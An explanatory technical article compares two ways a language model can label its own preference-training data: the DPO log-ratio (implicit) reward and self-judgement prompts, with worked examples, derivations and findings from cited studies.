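# A model's log-ratio reward and its own verbal judgement as sources of training labels

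## Background: how answers are ranked and why a model might rank its own

Most language models that answer questions are trained partly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. The labels can come from people, a separate model, or the model being trained. Developers can get labels from the model being trained in two ways. The *log-ratio reward* compares how much more likely each answer has become since an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). *Self-judgement* means prompting the model to say which answer is better. The two methods can rank the same pair differently, even though both use the same model.

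### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write an answer, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same machinery gives a probability for an answer that somebody else wrote. The program feeds in the prompt $x$ and the finished answer $y$, reads off the probability of each token that actually occurs, and multiplies:

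$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

Such products shrink fast. At 0.5 per token, a 150-token answer has probability $2^{-150}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Developers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The short answer above has a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, and the 150-token answer has one of about −104. Logarithms also turn the ratio of two models' probabilities into a subtraction. The sample code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sums the token log-probabilities under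 each of two models and takes the difference of the totals.

A high log-probability does not show that an answer is good. Each additional token can only lower the total, so long answers tend to score below short ones whatever their content. Probability also reflects what people write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

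### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

The measure of quality has to come from somewhere else, usually from *preference pairs*. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model already fine-tuned on good example answers writes both, and a person picks one. Picking an answer is much easier than writing one, for people and models alike, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons why such data works. The better answer may still be wrong, only less so than the other. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly discard the grade and keep only which answer was preferred.

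The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. It follows that preference pairs cannot settle how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another.

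A *scalar reward model*, which papers also call an explicit reward model, learns $r$ from the pairs. Developers take a language model and add an output layer that maps the internal state at the last token to a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

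The resulting number comes without a reason and can be odd. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, shows how an off-the-shelf reward model scores a sentence as it grows word by word. The fragment "I love to walk the dog" gets 2.305. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowers the score to −0.201. Such models aren't trained on half-sentences, so this example may exaggerate the problem for whole answers.

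### Training with a reference model

Given a scalar reward model, developers can train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

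$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen earlier checkpoint, commonly the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. In practice, a program subtracts $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer, so with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-probability is 10 higher than under the reference model loses one point. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues want this because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse into a few high-reward answers.

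The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that high-reward answers therefore gain probability only relative to where they started. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 1% and a mediocre one 10%, the good answer's reward is one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the good answer over the mediocre one by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the good answer goes from a tenth as likely to about three quarters as likely. It is still less probable than the mediocre answer, and only the change from the reference model shows that its reward is higher.

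Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Why developers turn to the model's own labels

All of these methods need labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a frontier model at under a cent. Labelling 60,000 pairs, the size of the public UltraFeedback dataset, would therefore cost at least $60,000 with humans and less than $600 with a frontier model.

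The labels also go out of date. Developers want labels for *on-policy answers*, meaning answers sampled from the policy they are training or scoring. For a Mistral model, these would be answers it has just written rather than GPT-4's answers to the same prompt. Each round of training changes the policy, so each round needs new answers and labels.

Human labels have drawbacks besides their cost. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model built from human preferences is limited by human ability. They add that the reward model usually stays frozen while the policy improves. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Mind the Gap* that human-trained reward models may offer little signal in domains where models already outperform people. A stronger model could do the labelling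 instead, but a developer at the frontier doesn't have one.

Giving up human labels risks adding bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models is consistent but biased. Random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but a systematic error pushes the policy in the same direction every time. When a model labels its own training data, there is no second party to catch that error.

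The hope behind self-labelling is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generation-verification gap*. A Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, is a textbook case: finding one can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed route takes one pass along it. Song and colleagues turn the idea into a measurable quantity. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, and let $f[w]$ be the same answers after reweighting by the model's own verification scores, for instance by discarding those with low scores. The gap is then

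$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of the answers its own filter keeps are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means the filter does not raise the share of correct answers.

Whether a given model has such a gap has to be measured. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B showed no positive gap with almost any verification method, although they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute, but only with some methods. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that verification does not automatically improve with scale or with skill at answering, and that training a model to generate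 better solutions did not improve its verification. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the first study measured the gain from filtering and the second measured verification skill over the course of training. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model that is better at answering is also better at checking answers.

### The two sources of labels

The log-ratio reward of an answer, which papers call the implicit reward, is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes the usual method, which compares a model after DPO with the same model before it, computes the reward of both answers, and labels the answer with the higher reward as preferred. If answer A has gone from a log-probability of −52 to −45, and answer B from −40 to −38, then A is labelled as preferred because it gained 7 and B gained 2, even though B is still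 more likely. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to on-policy answers, sampling sixteen per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest after a correction for length. The ratio can favour a correct answer even if the policy can't write it reliably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, for this to happen, the probability of correct answers never needs to grow by more than a constant factor over the reference model, so a rare answer can stay very rare. The policy must have had some preference training, though, because a policy identical to its reference model gives every answer a log-ratio of zero.

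For self-judgement, the same model receives the prompt, one or two answers and instructions for assessing them, and outputs a score or a verdict. Papers call this LLM-as-a-judge, with the policy as judge. Yuan and colleagues have their model write four answers to each prompt and score each answer out of five three times, then pair the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, skip the written verdict and read the probability of the token that stands for "the first answer is better". Self-judgement needs no reference model, but the model must be able to follow the judging instructions. It also explicitly relies on the generation-verification gap. *RLSR* (2025), for example, uses this gap to train models on integration problems and on Countdown puzzles, where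 the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers.

### What a fair comparison requires

The basic measure for either signal is *ranking accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which the signal scores the better answer higher. A coin toss gets 50%. An accuracy figure means little on its own because it depends heavily on the model and the pairs.

The log-ratio and the verbal judgement should come from the same checkpoint. Comparing a small model's log-ratio with a large model's judgement would mostly measure the difference between the models. Both signals should also be tested on the same pairs, because a sound answer next to gibberish is easy to rank, while two samples from one policy may barely differ. The pairs should be new to the model, because DPO fits the log-ratio to the labels of its training pairs. Zhou and colleagues note that the log-ratio's predictions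 on those pairs usually stay very close to the original labels, whether or not the labels were right.

The standard of correctness has to be independent of both the log-ratio and the model's own judgement. Mathematics problems with known answers provide such a standard with little effort. For open-ended prompts, researchers rely on human labels or a stronger outside model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels on 500 on-policy pairs to compare the log-ratio with scalar reward models, which is a reasonable choice. Those labels would be less reliable for comparing the log-ratio with self-judgement, because they are also a language model's verdicts and may share the biases of self-judgement.

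The hardest condition to meet is matching the training behind each signal. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on 1,630 examples of judging, kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings, and Zhou and colleagues added 2,000 judging examples. Chen and colleagues gave their judge none because they considered the model already good at following judging instructions, while their log-ratio came from a full round of DPO on UltraFeedback. Any difference between the signals in that set-up could come from the training as much as from the signals themselves. The same team matched the training more closely for its own scalar reward model, which started from the same Mistral-based checkpoint as the log-ratio's policy and learned from the same 60,000 pairs. Self-judgement cannot be matched as closely, because DPO optimises the log-ratio directly and affects judging only as a side effect of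 changing the shared weights. A study therefore has to report what training each signal received.

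## How the log-ratio becomes a reward

The log-ratio reward comes from an equation that links each reward to the policy that does best under it. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this equation to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### From a reward to the best policy

The starting point is the objective with the KL penalty, for one prompt $x$ and some reward $r$. Let $\Delta_\pi(y)$ stand for an answer's log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own answers, so they merge into one:

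$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta_\pi(y)\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then lets all the logarithms combine into one:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominators for all possible answers don't sum to one, so they aren't a probability distribution. Their sum is the *partition function*:

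$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy minimizes the objective. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reweighted reference model from the previous section.

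Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ answers of exactly ten tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the log-ratio reward, which takes one pass through each model to compute. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

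### Where Z cancels and where it does not

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For two answers to one prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and drops out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(y_2)\big)$$

The DPO loss puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one and fits it to the labelled pairs:

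$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is the loss of a scalar reward model, with the log-ratio in place of the output layer's number. Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio starts at zero. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, weighted by how badly the log-ratio ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and rises to 0.88 when it trails by two. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight to summarise forum posts, it mostly repeated a few words.

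$Z$ does not cancel when we compare answers to different prompts. Suppose every answer to one prompt has a reward of 5. The best policy then matches the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero. A second prompt has two answers with rewards of 1 and −1, equally likely under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the better one gets a log-ratio of about 0.57, so an answer worth 1 ranks above answers worth 5. A developer can use the log-ratio to pick the best of sixteen answers to one prompt, but not to find the prompts that the policy handles well or to select every answer above a fixed score.

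Scalar reward models share this problem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one is a pure log-ratio, the one for which $\log Z(x)$ is zero. DPO thus sets the constant by a convention that contains no information about which prompt has better answers.

The *gap* between two log-ratios on the same prompt does not contain $Z$, so gaps from different prompts are comparable. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute this gap for every preference pair, using an aligned model and its checkpoint from before alignment, and keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps. Models trained on that tenth beat models trained on the full data in more than 67.5% of cases. The gaps are ranked by signed value, so pairs where the log-ratio contradicts the label come first.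 The selection therefore mixes pairs whose log-ratios are nearly equal with pairs where either the log-ratio or the label is wrong.

### Conditions for the result

The derivation is exact only for the optimal policy, and it assumes that the policy can take any distribution over answers. Real models can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the model can express, and that "closest" depends on which answers appear most often in the data's comparisons.

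Their example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number. Raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, with the third in between. All three start with a probability of one third. Nearly all the preference pairs compare the first answer with the third. Judges prefer the first in 73% of these pairs, and DPO matches that figure by raising the number, which also makes the second answer less likely. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities end up near 37%, 30% and 33%. The log-ratio now ranks the second answer, which is the best, below the third, which is the worst, and the policy's average reward has dropped from 2 to about 1.97. This happens even with unlimited data drawn from the true preferences.

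One parameter for three answers is an extreme case, and a model with billions of parameters has much more freedom. The example proves that clean labels don't guarantee a correct ranking, but it doesn't prove that reversals are common. Gopalan and colleagues also built a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss to fit rewards the policy cannot express. In their experiments with language models, it consistently did better than DPO on held-out human preferences, so the problem probably does some harm in practice.

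The reference model must also give every answer a probability above zero, a condition called shared support. If it gives an answer zero probability, the ratio is undefined, and the best policy also gives that answer zero probability however high its reward. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so they meet this condition in theory, but very small probabilities still cause problems. If a single unusual token goes from a probability of $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$, the log-ratio of the whole answer rises by 6.9, as much as if ten ordinary tokens had each doubled in probability.

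The reference model must also be the one that the training used. Replacing it with another model $\pi'$ changes the score to

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi'} = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi'}$$

The extra term differs from answer to answer, so it does not cancel the way $Z$ does. It may improve or worsen the ranking, but the derivation no longer applies to the result.

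### What the number measures

The algebra works for any two models with shared support, however bad the policy is. If the reward is defined as the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, the policy is optimal for that reward when $\beta = 1$. For example, the log-ratio of a model fine-tuned to insult its users would reward insults. The log-ratio therefore measures what training changed, and it tracks quality only as far as the training labels did.

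Research on *on-policy distillation* makes use of this generality. In that method, a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities on them. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and a KL penalty of equal weight. The reference can be any model, because at equal weight it drops out of the objective. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives the same derivation token by token, for any reference with full support, and then multiplies the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The best student distribution becomes

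$$\log p^* = \lambda \log \pi_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda) \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log Z$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this is the teacher. Above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher, and the choice of reference starts to matter. *D²-OPD* (2026) calls the log-ratio between a teacher and its own reference the teacher's "post-training shift", a name that fits the log-ratio reward well. If preference training also made answers longer or changed their format, the shift includes those changes too. A later section covers the resulting errors.

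A good answer doesn't need a large log-ratio, or even a positive one. If the reference model already gives a correct answer a probability of 90%, its log-probability cannot rise by more than 0.11. It can still rank above the wrong answers if they lose probability. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one further. For example, a preferred answer with a log-ratio of −5 still ranks above a rejected one at −9. Lambert cites work suggesting that the lost probability goes to outputs outside the training data. If that is right, some of those outputs have a raised log-ratio that no label supported, which is a concern for anyone who uses the signal on new answers.

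### A worked example

Suppose a policy and its reference model give the following log-probabilities to two answers to one prompt:

- Answer A has 40 tokens, with −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference model.
- Answer B has 10 tokens, with −12 under the policy and −14 under the reference model.

Training raised A's log-probability by 6 and B's by 2, making A about 400 times as likely as before and B about 7 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 0.4 gives a preference for A of $\sigma(0.4)$, about 60%. The value of $\beta$ affects only the strength of the preference. With $\beta = 0.5$, which the same team used for summarisation, the same changes in log-probability give a difference of 2 and a preference of 88%.

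Other scores built from the same four log-probabilities don't all agree:

| Score | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward | $\beta\,(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Raw log-likelihood | $\log \pi$ | −40 | −12 | B |
| Average log-likelihood per token | $\log \pi \,/\, \lvert y \rvert$ | −1.0 | −1.2 | A |
| Average log-ratio per token | $(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})\,/\, \lvert y \rvert$ | 0.15 | 0.20 | B |

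Here $\lvert y \rvert$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Raw likelihood favours B mainly because B is short. The average likelihood removes that advantage and favours A, whose tokens are slightly more predictable on average. The total log-ratio also favours A, but it sums over four times as many tokens for A as for B. Training raised B's log-probability more per token.

The derivation supports using the total log-ratio of an answer, because the Bradley-Terry difference uses the whole sum of the per-token log-ratios. Dividing by length departs from the theory, but it is done for a practical reason, which is that a total can favour an answer for being long. Qi and colleagues report that their selection method stays effective without length normalisation, but they use the log-ratio to find difficult pairs, not to label them. In labelling, the total and the length-normalised log-ratio would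 give opposite labels to a pair like this one.

### Likelihood without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and train on the average log-likelihood:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" argues that training should optimise a model's own probabilities, because the model generates text from them without a reference model. After DPO, a model's likelihood and its log-ratio can rank answers very differently. On the UltraFeedback training pairs where the log-ratio favoured the preferred answer, the average per-token likelihood favoured the rejected answer almost half the time. A developer who labels answers by the likelihood of a DPO-trained policy therefore gets very different labels from one who uses its log-ratio.

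SimPO adds a required margin $\gamma$ to the usual loss, so the preferred answer has to lead by at least that much:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w \rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l \rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The division by length made a large difference when Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with and without it. They tested both versions on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after an adjustment for answer length, was 21.5% with the division and 11.9% without it. DPO got 15.1% in the same set-up. The version trained without the division wrote long, repetitive text.

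SimPO's reward also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's log-ratio did. Each reward came from a policy trained to optimise it, so this result does not carry over to the average likelihood of an arbitrary model. Before any preference training, average likelihood measures only how predictable the text is. SimPO cuts training time by roughly 20% and memory per processor by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-chosen settings but accept that one could happen.

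### Ratios between other pairs of models

*Dr. SoW* keeps the ratio but drops the requirement that DPO connects the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)$$

The strong model matches human preferences better, and the weak one can be any less aligned model of the same family. The paper tests 221 such pairs, 100 built from Llama 8B models and 121 from Mistral 7B models. It measures the distance between the two models in a pair by their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with a GPT-4 model as judge. It also measures how accurately the log-ratio ranks responses on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The ratio tends to be more accurate when the distance is larger, and its accuracy falls to about 50% when the distance is close to zero.

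This explains why, in *Dr. SoW*'s tests of models trained with several rounds of DPO, the original base model, which has had no fine-tuning, consistently worked better as the denominator than the previous round's model. The theory suggests using the previous round's model, since it was the reference in training. But two successive Mistral checkpoints in that experiment scored 15.5 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, so there was little improvement for the ratio to reflect.

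The paper recommends a weak model without any preference training, either a base model or one fine-tuned only on example answers, and a strong model from the same family. Almost any kind of preference training works for the strong model, though Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an exception. The paper suggests that this model's high Arena-Hard score comes from heavier training on example answers rather than closer alignment with human preferences.

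A wider distance isn't always better, though, as three Mistral models in the same paper show:

| Ratio | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model over fine-tuned model | 82.4% | 73.8% | 77% |
| DPO model over base model | 62.8% | 71.9% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned model over base model | 52.8% | 70.0% | 67% |

Log-ratios add up along a chain of models, so the log-ratio of the DPO model to the base model is the sum of the log-ratios for the DPO stage and the earlier fine-tuning stage. On safety, the log-ratio for the fine-tuning stage ranks pairs of responses little better than chance, so including it adds mostly noise. It is probably best to choose two models that differ mainly in the quality the developer wants to measure. The gap between their scores on a general benchmark is a rough guide to this.

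*DreOPD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for flow-matching models, a type of image generator. A reference close to the teacher gives a weak training signal, and slightly degrading the reference strengthens it. The supporting proof assumes that the degraded model differs from the teacher only in how well it matches the reward. That assumption matters for labelling because doubling every log-ratio would not, by itself, change any ranking.

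Labels from a poor pair also train poor models. *Dr. SoW* labelled answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained that model on them with SimPO. Training raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.9% with labels from the DPO model over the fine-tuned model, but only to 23.3% with labels from the fine-tuned model over the base model. Labels from ArmoRM, a strong scalar reward model, raised it to 55.2%.

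The ratio is also sensitive to the text around the prompt. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" for both models raised overall accuracy from 77.2% to 80.1%, and accuracy on reasoning from 73.8% to 87.8%. That sentence contains no information about which answer is right, so part of the ratio's error on reasoning must come from how the prompt is presented. Instructions and worked examples chosen to suit each prompt's domain raised overall accuracy to 82.6%. Accuracy figures from studies with different prompt formats are therefore hard to compare.

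### One model under two prompts

A ratio can also come from a single model with two different instructions. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, use a positive prompt $p_+$, which tells the model to follow strict ethical and safety rules, and a negative prompt $p_-$, which permits any content regardless of ethics. The score for a pair of answers to a question $q$ is

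$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

A positive score favours $a_1$. The method assumes that a token that makes an answer less harmful is more likely under the positive prompt than under the negative one. Liu and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that the formula is hard to justify directly. The assumption could fail, for example, on a harmless question that sounds dangerous, if the positive prompt makes a refusal more likely even though refusing is the worse answer.

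The idea grew out of *RLCD* (2023), which uses contrasting prompts to *write* the two answers and always labels the one from the positive prompt as better. Sampling is random, so the positive prompt sometimes produces the worse answer. Liu and colleagues generate pairs in the same way and then score them with the formula. They limit the score to a fixed range and use it to set how far apart DPO should push the two answers. With GPT-4 as judge on a safety dataset, their 7B model won 30% of comparisons against a version trained without the score, lost 17% and tied the rest. The score therefore seems to add information beyond which prompt produced each answer.

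This signal needs no preference training and no second model, but it covers only what the prompts describe. *Dr. SoW* tested a variant that compares the same model with and without a safety instruction. It ranked 82.3% of the safety pairs correctly, but only 50 to 58% of the pairs in other areas. The log-ratio reward, by contrast, can reflect everything people favored when they labeled the data, including things nobody thought to write down.

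### Choosing a reference model, and the problem of closed models

For a policy trained with DPO, the natural reference is the checkpoint at which DPO started. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable checkpoint for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning the pretrained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers alone. This brings the reference closer to the unknown model that generated the data. But the fine-tuning has to happen before DPO, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished policy without its reference. They can try an earlier model of the same family as the reference and check the resulting ranking accuracy on labelled pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) includes DPO models only when their reference model is available.

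Once developers have both models, scoring takes little compute because neither model has to generate anything. The reference model doesn't change during a round of training, so developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance and store them. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory during DPO training by 50%.

A user who sees only the text of a closed model can't compute the signal, because it requires the probability of every token in a *given* answer under both the policy and the reference model. Sampling can't replace these probabilities. The 150-token answer from the previous section had a probability of $2^{-150}$, so the user would have to draw about $10^{45}$ answers to see it once. An interface that reports log-probabilities for supplied text would provide the numerator, but the user would still need the earlier checkpoint for the denominator. The contrastive-prompt ratio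 doesn't need a second model, but it still requires log-probabilities.

The user could instead score the closed model's answers with a pair of open models, as in *Dr. SoW*. The labels would then reflect what training changed in the open models, which may be a reasonable proxy for the closed model's own log-ratio. Self-judgement still works on a closed model because it needs only text.

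## How a model is asked to judge

A developer who uses self-judgement has to decide what to ask the model for and how to turn its output into a label. Either decision can change the label, even when the model and the answers stay the same.

### A score for each answer

In the simplest format, the model sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. Scoring sixteen answers takes sixteen calls, and the model has to generate only the score in each call. Unlike the log-ratio, scores also put answers to different prompts on one scale.

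But scores are coarse. Suppose the same model judges answers A and B from the previous section, whose log-ratio rewards were 0.6 and 0.2. (All of its verdicts on this pair are invented.) It gives both answers 4 out of 5, so they tie and the pair yields no label.

Ties are common when a model scores answers. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct score its own answers from 1 to 10. Most scores were 7, 8 or 9, and 42.78% of the answer pairs tied.

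Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible score. Averaging the scores, weighted by these probabilities, can separate two responses that would both most likely get a 4. Suppose the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 20%, 60% and 20% for response A, and 10%, 60% and 30% for response B. The averages are 4.0 and 4.2, so B gets the preferred label. This method requires no extra generation, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities. Without them, a developer can sample several scores and average those, as Yuan and colleagues did with three.

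*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely verdict with the average for GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human votes. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%, with ties counted as half right.

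Nearly all of that gain came from the 35% of pairs whose most likely scores were tied. On those pairs, the average favoured the right answer 69% of the time. On the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. A developer who uses the most likely scores and drops the ties therefore gets fewer labels but loses little accuracy.

### Finer scales

Asking for a score from 1 to 100 doesn't reliably reduce ties or improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale from 9 points to 99, Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but its accuracy didn't improve. GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell by about two points.

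In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so only the range differed. The models' average agreed best with the students' average on the 0–5 scale. The intraclass correlation, for which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. These differences are small, and on the MT-Bench items agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. The correlation is also lower when a judge scores every item too generously, but this doesn't affect labels that depend only on which score is higher.

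In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, with six small models. Each range was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the range on a separate labelled sample worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10, so it is worth testing a few ranges on labelled pairs from the task at hand.

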